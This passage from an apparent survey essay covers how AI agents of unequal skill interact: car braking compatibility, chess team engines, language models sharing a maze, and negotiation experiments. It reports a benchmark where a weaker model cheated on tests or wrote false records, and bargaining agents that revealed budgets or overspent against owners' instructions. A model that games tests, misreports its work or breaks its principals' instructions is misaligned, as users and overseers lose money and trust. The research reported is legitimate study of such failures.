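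Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a higher maximum braking makes the guarantee hold more often but produces more defensive driving. If the older car assumed no limit, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and leave 60 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the figures, which may differ between automated and human drivers and between dry and icy roads. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised the right category, and a message from the car ahead about its brakes could help it do so.

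### Why passing the same test is not enough

A regulator cannot rule out the braking problem just by testing every new car model with a standard reference car. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) proves that two cars can each be safe with the reference car and still be unsafe with each other.

In the braking example, suppose both cars are tested against a reference car that brakes at 5 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds, with a 20 m gap in every test. The older car passes whether it is in front of the reference car or behind it. The newer car does too, because the reference car reacts quickly enough to need only a 19 m gap when following it. But on the road, the older car still runs into the newer one.

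Li, Fiaschi and colleagues define a stricter test. A car passes only if it brakes no harder than the hardest-braking reference car. It must also stop within the longest stopping distance among the reference cars, unless it could safely follow the hardest-braking car that might exist. If 10 m/s² is the most that any car can brake, both cars in the example fail. If the regulator then adds the older car to the reference set, the older car passes, and the newer one passes only if its maker limits its braking to 5 m/s². The regulator's choice of reference cars therefore determines which makers have to adapt their cars.

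They also simulated warehouse robots that differed only in which nearby squares they checked before stopping to let another robot pass. Of 256 designs, 38 worked with copies of themselves. The largest group in which every combination worked had five designs, and most groups had only two before adding any other design would cause a failure. All 38 would have passed tests in which every robot had the same design, although a robot that yields to its left and one that yields to its right are bound to collide.

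### IEEE 2846

The industry standard IEEE 2846, issued by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in April 2022, covers the assumptions that developers make about other road users. IEEE (2022) still lists that edition as active, together with an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane changes and more kinds of road user. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft of the amendment was on sale in May 2026 and the final version was due that summer. Eight companies vote in the working group, including Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla.

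The standard applies to *safety-related models*, the parts of a driving system that represent safe behaviour, of which RSS is one example. For each of several common situations, it names the quantities that a developer must make an assumption about. An overview by IEEE (2022) includes these:

| Situation | Assumptions about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind it | maximum braking |
| Driving in front of it | maximum acceleration, minimum braking, maximum reaction time |
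| Driving beside it | maximum sideways speed and acceleration, maximum reaction time |

The middle row is most important for the newer car in the braking example. Its developer has to consider how poorly the car behind might brake, as well as how well the car ahead might brake. At junctions, developers must allow for other drivers who ignore a signal or give up their right of way.

An assumption must cover behaviour that is *reasonably foreseeable*, meaning technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. The standard does not set the figures. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes how developers can find suitable values and check them. The overview found only two precedents in regulation.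 German rules let an automated car assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which would require the older car in the example to leave 40 m. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

Two companies can therefore follow the standard and choose incompatible figures. One company's car might assume that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s², while the other company's car might brake at 8 m/s². Li, Fiaschi and colleagues observe that the standard does not prescribe how the automated car itself should behave or guarantee that cars that comply with it are safe together. The IEEE working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard also excludes errors of perception and prediction, such as when a car with correct assumptions fails to see a cyclist.

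IEEE 2846 concerns what an automated car should expect from other road users. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes also measuring what they can reasonably expect from the automated car. A manoeuvre that looks safe can cause a crash if nobody nearby expects it.

### Zoox's unnecessary braking

Two crashes in April 2024 involved this kind of surprise. In Las Vegas, a Zoox test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox and crossed from the left of the car's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car. Both cars had a safety driver, according to Zoox's report to the US road-safety regulator,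 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The regulator's investigation, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concluded that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, such as motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox updated the software in 2024 and recalled it on 258 vehicles in March 2025. The company argued that there was no defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor. It also reported no repeat of the two problems after April 28, 2024.

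The following-distance rule would not have protected these riders, because they were moving past the car rather than keeping a gap behind it. The braking was a fault in the Zoox software and could have occurred in any traffic. Whether it caused a crash depended on who was behind. A second Zoox following at the RSS distance would have had room to stop if its assumptions about braking were right.

A false alarm is dangerous when it makes a car do something drastic. If one anticipated collision in ten is real, a car that always brakes hard will do so ten times to prevent one crash, each time putting whoever is behind at risk. Slowing a little in doubtful cases makes each false alarm less risky.

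### The case for making the stronger agent adapt

In the braking example, either the older car can leave a longer gap or the newer one can brake more gently. The argument that the stronger agent should make the change has four premises:

1. The stronger agent can foresee the weaker one's error.
2. It can prevent the harm more cheaply than the weaker agent can.
3. Some of the harm falls on third parties, such as passengers and pedestrians, who chose neither agent.
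4. Whoever can foresee harm to third parties and prevent it most cheaply should do so.

If all four hold, the stronger agent should make up for the weaker one's errors.

A stronger agent cannot always predict what weaker ones will do. Strong chess engines predict weak players' moves poorly, and a car with excellent brakes may have poor rear cameras. Agreed limits make anticipating others easier, because the newer car only has to allow for the possibility that a car behind brakes at 5 m/s², without working out which cars do. An error outside those limits, such as a sudden swerve across two lanes, may surprise the stronger agent as much as any other.

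It is often plausible that a stronger agent loses little by keeping to such a limit, because it usually has more than one way to avoid a crash. Suppose the newer car is travelling at 20 m/s. If it needs 1 second to react and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 20 + 25 = 45 m. If it can react in a quarter of a second, it can brake at only 5 m/s² and still stop in 5 + 40 = 45 m. The older car can then follow safely with a 20 m gap, and the child in the road is in no more danger because the newer car's stopping distance is the same.

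Sometimes the weaker agent is easier to change. If the older car's maker still sends it updates, a single change to its following distance could protect it from every new model, instead of each maker of new cars having to test and limit how its cars brake. The older car's owner would lose some time, but nobody would have to replace hardware.

Much of the argument's moral force comes from the risk to third parties. If the only people at risk were two owners who knew what they had bought, they could settle the matter between themselves, but a pedestrian has no say in that agreement. Making allowances for a weaker agent can also endanger third parties. A car that slows to help an older one merge may surprise a motorcyclist behind, and one that brakes gently to protect the car following it may hit someone in front. The stronger agent has to consider everyone it could harm, including people who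 are nowhere near the weaker agent.

Legal economists call the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost the *cheapest cost avoider*. Requiring that party to act leaves open who should pay. For example, a newer car could brake gently to protect an older one, while the older car's owner pays for the delay through insurance or a road charge. Separating who acts from who pays answers part of the first objection below.

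### Objections

If newer cars always make up for an older car's errors, its owner has less reason to replace it. Suppose the older car's crashes cost its owner 100 units a year, and a replacement costs 60. The owner replaces it. Now suppose newer cars make allowances for the older car, which reduces its crash cost to 20 but costs their own owners 50 in lost time. The older car's owner now saves money by keeping it, although the total cost has risen from 60 to 70. Charging that owner for the 50 would restore the reason to upgrade.

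This incentive works only if the owner can upgrade. A charge on owners of HW3 Teslas would only push them towards buying another car. Charging the maker might work better, since it decides how long to support old hardware and whether to offer a replacement.

A weaker agent whose software learns from experience may also start to push in if other cars always wait for it. People do this too, but a driver who pushes in risks being hurt. A program responds only to the penalties in its training, and if crashes are rare because others always brake, it may learn that pushing in carries no penalty. Its developer could penalize it whenever it forces another car to brake, even if no crash follows.

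If the stronger car never gave way, other drivers would gain nothing by pushing in, but it would get into crashes that it could have avoided. RSS compromises by letting a car with right of way proceed normally and requiring extra effort only once a situation has become dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. If two cars each give way in case the other is weaker, both could wait indefinitely, and robotaxis have already blocked one another in Austin.

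There are also physical limits to how far a stronger agent can make allowances for a weaker one. If a car behind could brake at only 2 m/s², the newer car would have to brake just as gently for a 20 m gap to be safe. It would then take 100 m to stop after it began to brake, instead of 25 m. Even reacting instantly would save only 20 m of the extra distance. Taking the weaker car off the road, or keeping it to slow streets, would be better than making everyone else drive as if it were behind them. A duty on stronger agents to allow for weaker ones therefore needs a minimum standard for the weaker ones.

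### Right of way and liability

A driver with right of way still has a duty of care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include this duty in RSS by requiring a car to avoid a crash that another driver is about to cause, if it can do so without causing a second crash. The car assumes that the other driver will carry on as before, and looks for a path that avoids the collision and ends in a safe position. The manoeuvre must stay within set limits on acceleration and, when it begins, must respect the car's duties to everyone else nearby. For example, a car may swerve to avoid a driver who drifts into its lane, but it may not swerve into the path of a cyclist.

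This duty is narrower than a duty to make up for every error, because it begins only once there is danger. For example, when the newer car has to make an emergency stop, it can do little for the older car following 20 m behind. It would have had to plan for that car earlier, by slowing sooner or leaving more room ahead.

Liability rules affect whether companies invest in that sort of planning. Wansley (2021) argues in *The End of Accidents* that existing rules give them too little reason to. On his reading of the data, the most advanced automated cars rarely cause crashes but often fail to avoid preventable ones caused by other road users' errors. If the other person was careless, a company may be able to pay less or nothing under *comparative negligence*, a rule that divides responsibility between the parties, so it gains little by preventing the crash.

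Wansley proposes making companies responsible for every crash in which their car touches another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of fault. A company would then prevent a crash whenever doing so cost less than the harm. Other scholars have proposed making it easier to sue companies, but Wansley objects that their reforms either ignore comparative negligence or keep some form of it.

His proposal supports the argument for adaptation when an automated car meets a careless human driver, who still has a strong reason to avoid injury. It is harder to apply when two companies' automated cars collide, because both have made contact, so another rule is needed to divide the cost. If the older car's company paid nothing, it would have less reason to fix or retire the car. If each company always paid half, one that had worked hard to avoid crashes would still pay for a rival's neglect. Dividing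 the cost according to what each company could have prevented, and at what expense, would preserve both companies' incentives, but a court would need detailed records from both cars.

Traffic law could also give different cars different duties. Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles*, argue that current rules assume human limits and a worst-case driver. They propose separate rules for automated cars, which they expect to follow complicated instructions more reliably than people. They simulated opening a bus lane to automated cars and measured delays, not safety. When 10% of cars were automated and all of them could use the lane, the average passenger's delay fell from 622 seconds to 64. When every car was automated, the same rule raised the delay to 1,284 seconds because every car could use the lane. Rules that assign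 duties by capability may likewise need revision as older cars disappear.

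## Cooperating with a weaker partner

Limits on how hard cars brake can keep them from colliding, but agents that share a task also have to build on each other's choices. When a strong agent and a weak one take turns, each choice by the strong agent affects how hard the weak one's next turn will be. An agent is *skill-compatible* if it leaves a weaker partner in situations the partner can handle well.

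Suppose a chess engine and a beginner play on the same team, and a coin toss decides which of them makes the team's next move. The engine can choose among three moves:

| Move | Chance of winning if the engine moves next | Chance of winning if the beginner moves next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daring sacrifice | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| A simple, solid move | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| The move the beginner would have made | 60% | 50% | 55% |

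A chess engine partnered with a beginner might have to choose between a sacrifice, the move the beginner would play, and a solid move. The sacrifice is strongest if the engine can follow it up itself, but the beginner will probably miss the only good continuation. Copying the beginner leads to positions the beginner knows but repeats the beginner's mistakes. A skill-compatible engine, meaning one designed to play well with a weaker partner, chooses the solid move.

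### Two team games in chess

Hamade and colleagues built engines of this kind and tested them in two team games. The weak player on every team was the version of Maia that imitates people rated 1100, about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess. The opposing team's strong player was Leela, playing at a superhuman level.

In the first game, *tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays, and the partners cannot consult. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to a person at any moment. In the second game, *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it.

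They tried three designs for the strong partner:

- The *tree agent* searches ahead as a strong engine does, but it relies on Maia's own estimates of which moves are likely and who is winning. It therefore explores the positions that a weak player would tend to reach.
- The *look-ahead agent* considers who might move next and picks the move with the best average result.
- The *attuned agent* is a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on games between mixed teams. They generated 10,000 such games for each version.

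In tag team, the look-ahead agent chooses the move

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{s} w(m, s)$$

where $w(m, s)$ is the team's chance of winning after move $m$, and $s$ is one of four equally likely sequences. The opponents' next move comes from either Leela or Maia, and the team's own next move comes from either the agent or its partner. The agent needs a model of all three other players to work this out.

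The table shows each agent's share of the points against the team of Leela and Maia, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column is for ordinary chess against Leela, without partners.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55% | 55% | 4.5–12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

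All three designs beat Leela's team, although they lose heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. Their advantage must come from how they affect the weak players. A second Maia in the same role did far worse than Leela, so being weak and similar to the partner is not enough.

### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

Hamade and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage by measuring how many percentage points of winning chance each move lost, as judged by Leela. In tag team, the look-ahead agent's moves lost 1.37 points on average and Leela's lost 1.16. The agent's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move and Leela's lost 4.21, although both partners were copies of the same program, Maia. The agent's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

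These figures also show why a second Maia fails as the strong partner. Its own moves would lose about 2 to 3 points more than Leela's, while even the best agent gained less than 1 point through the weak players.

An agent can create such a difference by *helping* (giving its partner positions that are easy to play) or by *tricking* (giving the weak opponent positions that are easy to get wrong). The look-ahead agent did both. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more when it moved right after the agent than right after the agent's partner. The partner lost less when the agent had made the team's previous move, by 0.61 points if the opposing Maia had replied in between and by 1.88 if Leela had. Leela helped its own partner by only 0.30 and 0.12 points in the same situations and did not trick the opposing Maia.

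Hamade and colleagues then built one version of the look-ahead agent that only tricked and another that only helped. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57%. Two robots carrying a table together have no weak opponent to trick, so the 57% score better indicates how much skill-compatibility helps in ordinary cooperation. The rest of the look-ahead agent's advantage came from tricking the weaker agent on the opposing side.

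The tree and attuned agents had a slower effect. Their weak partners lost less than the opposing Maia even when weak players had made both of the previous two moves, which suggests that these agents steered the game towards positions that suited their side.

The tree agent scored 60% in hand and brain, although its choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average, so the score was not mainly due to helping its partner. But when its choice of piece made its partner switch to the move it would have played, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 when Leela's choice had the same effect.

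### Partners with different weaknesses

The three designs relied on a model of the partner, so Hamade and colleagues also tested them with partners they had not been built for. When paired with a Maia that imitates 1900-rated players, the look-ahead agent built for the 1100 version still won in tag team, with 53%, but scored only 45.5% in hand and brain. The look-ahead agent built for the 1900 partner scored 65.5% in tag team and 55% in hand and brain.

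Overestimating the partner's skill did less harm than underestimating it. Every agent built for the 1900 partner still beat Leela's team when playing with the 1100 version. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents built for the weaker partner set riskier traps, which fail against better players. A developer who does not know how weak a partner will be may therefore do better to assume too much skill than too little.

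They also tested the look-ahead agent with 23 programs that each imitated an individual player. The agent used the general Maia nearest in rating as its model. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23 programs.

The researchers weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100 Maia, though it made different mistakes. The look-ahead agent built for Maia scored 44% with this partner, while one built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. Two legacy agents with the same benchmark score may therefore need different treatment from a stronger partner.

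### Language models in a shared maze

The chess partners could not talk to each other, whereas language models can explain what they know and ask for help. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well 32 language models do this when two agents solve a maze together. Each maze was a six-by-six grid, and each agent saw a map with half the squares hidden. Together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other, but they had to agree on every move and had at most 50 messages.

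The main score is the share of the route completed. If the shortest route is eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. A model first solved mazes alone, with either a complete map or both half-maps, and then worked with a copy of itself, each holding one half-map.

Half of the models solved nearly every maze when given a complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini reached the goal in only 1% of runs, although the model could solve such mazes alone. Pairs of GPT-4.1 reached it in 23% of runs, pairs of o3 in 66% and pairs of GPT-5 in 97%. Smaller models that developers had trained to imitate larger ones lost the most. Mixing different models did not cause these drops, since both models in each pair were the same.

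Davidson and colleagues, who presented the study at the COLM conference in 2026, also paired different models, and the result often depended on which one wrote first:

| Models A and B | Two copies of A | Two copies of B | A starts | B starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
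| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Grok-3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Most pairs of different models, including o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, scored between the two models' results when each was paired with a copy of itself. The weaker model's limits are enough to explain this. The stronger model could veto a bad move, but it could not fill in what its partner failed to report about the half of the map it couldn't see. Even GPT-5, when paired with GPT-5-nano, reached the goal in only 65% of runs when GPT-5 started and 51% when GPT-5-nano started.

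Grok-3 and GPT-4.1-mini each scored about 0.4 with a copy of itself, but they scored only 0.16 together when GPT-4.1-mini started. The margin of error is 0.07, so pairing different models seems to have caused the failure. Such pairing may also help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with Gemini starting, did better together than either did with a copy of itself. But their lead over two copies of Gemini was within the margin of error, and the score for two copies of Claude is too low because they sometimes split up to explore separately and the grading program could not follow them.

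A stronger model can be a worse partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when each worked with a copy of itself, but Flash did much better than Pro when each was paired with Flash-Lite and wrote first. Davidson and colleagues observed that Pro tended to write short messages, which worked between two copies of Pro but gave a weaker partner too little information.

### How the first message affects the rest

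The agents first had to agree on what their words referred to, which linguists call *grounding*. In one run, two copies of Grok-3 wrote coordinates in different orders, one with the row first and the other with the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same squares in either order, so the mismatch went undetected. The copies then disagreed about whether (1,2) was a wall because each was referring to a different square.

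A run that o3 started with GPT-4.1-mini went better. o3 numbered the rows and columns from zero, wrote out its half of the map, and gave the start as (0,0) and the goal as (5,5). It then proposed moving down to (1,0) and asked what its partner could see nearby and along the likely route. GPT-4.1-mini used the same coordinates to confirm that (1,0) was open and report a wall just beyond it, at (2,0), which was hidden on o3's map.

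When GPT-4.1-mini started, it only suggested moving right. o3, the stronger model, copied its partner's habit of planning one step at a time. It agreed and proposed another step to the right. It mentioned row and column numbers, but didn't write out its map or ask for the other half.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern across 53 pairings. Runs in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for the rest. Agents planned this far ahead more often when they had first agreed on a shared map. Stronger models do more of both, and although the researchers controlled for model strength, an unmeasured factor could still explain part of the correlation.

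### Relay inference

A more direct test changes which model writes the first messages. Suppose a company can use o3 or the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, and has to work with another company's agent that runs on GPT-4.1-mini. In *relay inference*, the company writes its first messages with o3 and the rest with GPT-4.1-mini.

Davidson and colleagues made this switch after two, four, six or eight messages. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the score for both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In that message, o3 set up coordinates and a way of sharing information that the weaker models could keep using. It could not have revealed the route, because it had seen only half the map.

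The reverse order worked less well. When two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 recovered less of the loss the longer the weak models had been talking. A company with a limited budget for the stronger model should therefore use it at the start instead of saving it for emergencies, at least in tasks where the partners first have to agree on a common description.

### Unfamiliar partners and more realistic tasks

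The chess agents had a model of their partner, and the mazes had fixed rules and a known answer. Later experiments relax some of these conditions. *NestRL* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-6.1 that had no training with its partners. It always succeeded with partners that followed a fixed strategy, whether or not their abilities matched. With partners that adapted to it, it succeeded in 89% of runs when abilities were alike and 33% when they differed. Adaptation and a difference in ability each did little harm alone, but together they accounted for most of the failures.

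A strong partner's advice may also be too hard to follow. In tests on mathematics, programming and vehicle routing, *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a strong and a weak agent together did about as well as two weak ones, and sometimes worse. It suggests that the strong agents' long chains of reasoning overload the weak ones.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) found that long messages can be a problem even between copies of the same model. On the same maze task, two copies of GPT-5.4-nano almost never succeeded when each received the other's full response, although the model solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

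The agents did better when they sent only a probability for each possible next move, if a small separate program first corrected the probabilities. The correction is meant to improve *calibration*, so that moves given a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. It at least doubled the success rate after four rounds for all four models tested. Part of the gain was specific to these mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule against moving up or left worked about as well as the correction.

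Weak partners do not always hold a team back. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes a team of up to four different models that shared notes through a common store. The weaker models scored more than ten percentage points higher than they had alone, and the strongest, Kimi-K2.5, scored a few points higher. The researchers scored each model separately, so a strong one could ignore a poor note. In the maze, by contrast, neither agent could move without the other's consent.

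A good partner also has to recognise when the other is better placed to act. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model and a person each had one piece in a maze, and the team won when either piece reached the target. On each turn, the model could move its own piece or let the person move. Three models nearly always solved such mazes alone. They almost always took the first move themselves when the person had no advantage, but gave it to the person about 80% of the time when the person's piece was closer to the target. A fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and involved the person about as often wherever the pieces were. All four human players had co-written the paper, so the result may not hold for people who know less about the task.

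There is still little evidence from real work. *AgentRoom* (2026) compared pairs of coding agents in a shared workspace. A mixed pair of Claude Sonnet and Codex got the highest marks from an AI grader but passed fewer tests on average than two copies of Sonnet. The mixed pair had only three scored runs. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) added time pressure with a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other reads the instructions for defusing it. None of the tested models defused a bomb in real time, although nine out of ten pairs of people did.

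The broadest test is in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026). It has 240 tasks, built from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and software problems, and scores each of 18 models only on tasks it could solve alone. In 30 of the tasks, the model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on its tests or written a false record. To pass, the stronger model has to check the earlier work, repair it and tell the team.

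The five leading models passed 97% of these tasks when the earlier work was sound, but 81% when the weaker model had cheated. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the runs with cheating and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%, so models that are all strong alone differ widely in how well they take over from a partner that cheated. Wu and colleagues scripted the teammates that created the problems, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out partners that change their behaviour in unplanned ways. The drop may also come more from the cheating than from the partner's weakness, since a strong model can leave a false record too.

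## Gaining at a weaker agent's expense

A weak partner in the maze held both agents back because they shared a goal. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposing goals, so one can profit from the other's mistakes. Gaining from a predictable mistake is exploitation. Measuring how much the other side lost requires first deciding what a fair deal would have been.

### Exploitation, competition and joint gains

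Suppose a seller would accept any price above 40 euros for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 100. The sale creates a gain of 60 euros, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. At 90 euros, the buyer is still 10 euros better off than with no sale. But if two equally capable agents would have agreed on 70, the buyer has lost 20 euros by using a weaker one. Economists often use the *Nash bargaining solution* as a standard of fairness. It is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, here $(p-40)(100-p)$ for a price $p$, and it also gives 70 euros.

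An agent can lose to a better competitor without being exploited, because exploitation requires the losing agent to make an error. A shop that delivers a day sooner takes customers from its rivals even if they make no mistakes, and a trading program can win the same way by being faster. But if a buying agent reveals its budget whenever a seller asks, a selling agent that raises its price to match is exploiting that error.

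A stronger agent can also increase the total, for example by proposing a delivery date that suits both sides better. Suppose two weak agents divide a gain of 60 equally, and one owner then upgrades:

| | Total gain | Upgraded side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| After, if the weaker side benefits | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| After, if the weaker side loses | 80 | 55 | 25 |

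In the middle row, the weaker side's share falls from 50% to 44%, but its owner is 5 units better off. The upgrade leaves the weaker side worse off only in the last row.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models could usually state what the other side wanted but rarely used that knowledge to coordinate their concessions over several turns. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side had more effect on the result. A stronger agent may therefore gain from a weaker one without planning to exploit it, just by opening with a better price.

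### Project Deal

The best evidence from trade in real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers became instructions for their agents. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval.

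Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed. In one of the all-Opus runs, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants exchanged their goods according to those deals.

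Every run offered the same goods, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

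Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for $18.63. Part of that $5.55 gap probably reflects different goods, because the buyer's model accounted for only $2.45 in the comparison of identical items.

Anthropic did not run an all-Haiku market, but its estimates suggest what one would have looked like. If the seller's and buyer's effects simply add up, an item that costs $20 between two Opus agents would sell at these prices:

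| Seller | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $20.00 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.77 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.32 |

Prices in the two uniform markets would be almost the same, so Haiku's owners lose money on price only because some of the other agents are stronger.

In one case, Haiku clearly did worse by opening too low. It offered a lab-grown ruby for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the same stone, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. If Haiku regularly opens too low, other agents can learn to expect low opening prices from it.

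The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint and scores near either end meaning that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in three, but with so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

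The participants were volunteers from a single AI company who traded mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and only 52 of them finished the survey. The price effects may also be overstated, because Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change its prices, so participants could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

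### Mistakes that cost users money

Larger gaps in ability do more damage. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost. The researchers took two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, as the baseline and then replaced one of them with a weaker model:

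| Weaker model | As a buyer, paid | As a seller, received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% more | 7% less |

These are percentages of the price, and a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the price, selling them for 14% less cuts the profit by 70%.

Some agents also broke their owners' instructions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 3% or less for the six strongest models. As sellers, Qwen2.5-7B accepted less than the wholesale cost in 7.9% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.8%.

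Several buying agents paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. Typically the seller asked about the budget early, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller then based its offer on that figure. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because buyers make the error regularly and the seller's gain is the buyer's loss. Buyers with large budgets also settled too early, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets.

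Other failures benefited nobody. Weak buyers with low budgets often kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the negotiation hit its limit of 30 rounds.

### Bargaining between newer models

Most of those models are now old, but a similar pattern appears in newer ones. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the three oldest models agreed to a contract that lost one side money in 19.2% of cases, while the three flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did. Older agents therefore make this mistake even when no stronger agent is present.

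The division of the gains does depend on the mixture. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

GPT-5-mini got a smaller share against GPT-5.2 than against its own copy, whether it was buying or selling. Mixed and uniform pairs both achieved about 96% of the possible total gain, so mixing moved money from GPT-5-mini's owner to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5-mini lost more as a seller than as a buyer, as the weak models had in the consumer experiment. GPT-5.2 got its better price as a seller partly by holding out longer.

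A model that ranks high on general benchmarks can still bargain poorly. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other two companies' flagships, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Someone who buys a leading model could therefore still have the weaker agent in a negotiation.

Instructions mattered more in Liang and Xu's experiment than in Project Deal. They told both agents how quickly a deal lost value for each side, and these figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the agents' shares. Negotiators who lose less by waiting usually get better terms. An owner could therefore partly make up for a weaker model by setting a slower rate of loss for it, although both agents in this experiment knew both figures.

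Later releases still differ in how well they bargain. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated shop and negotiated with simulated suppliers. Accepting the first quote scores 0.50, and paying only the supplier's cost would score 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596.

### Larger totals and larger shares

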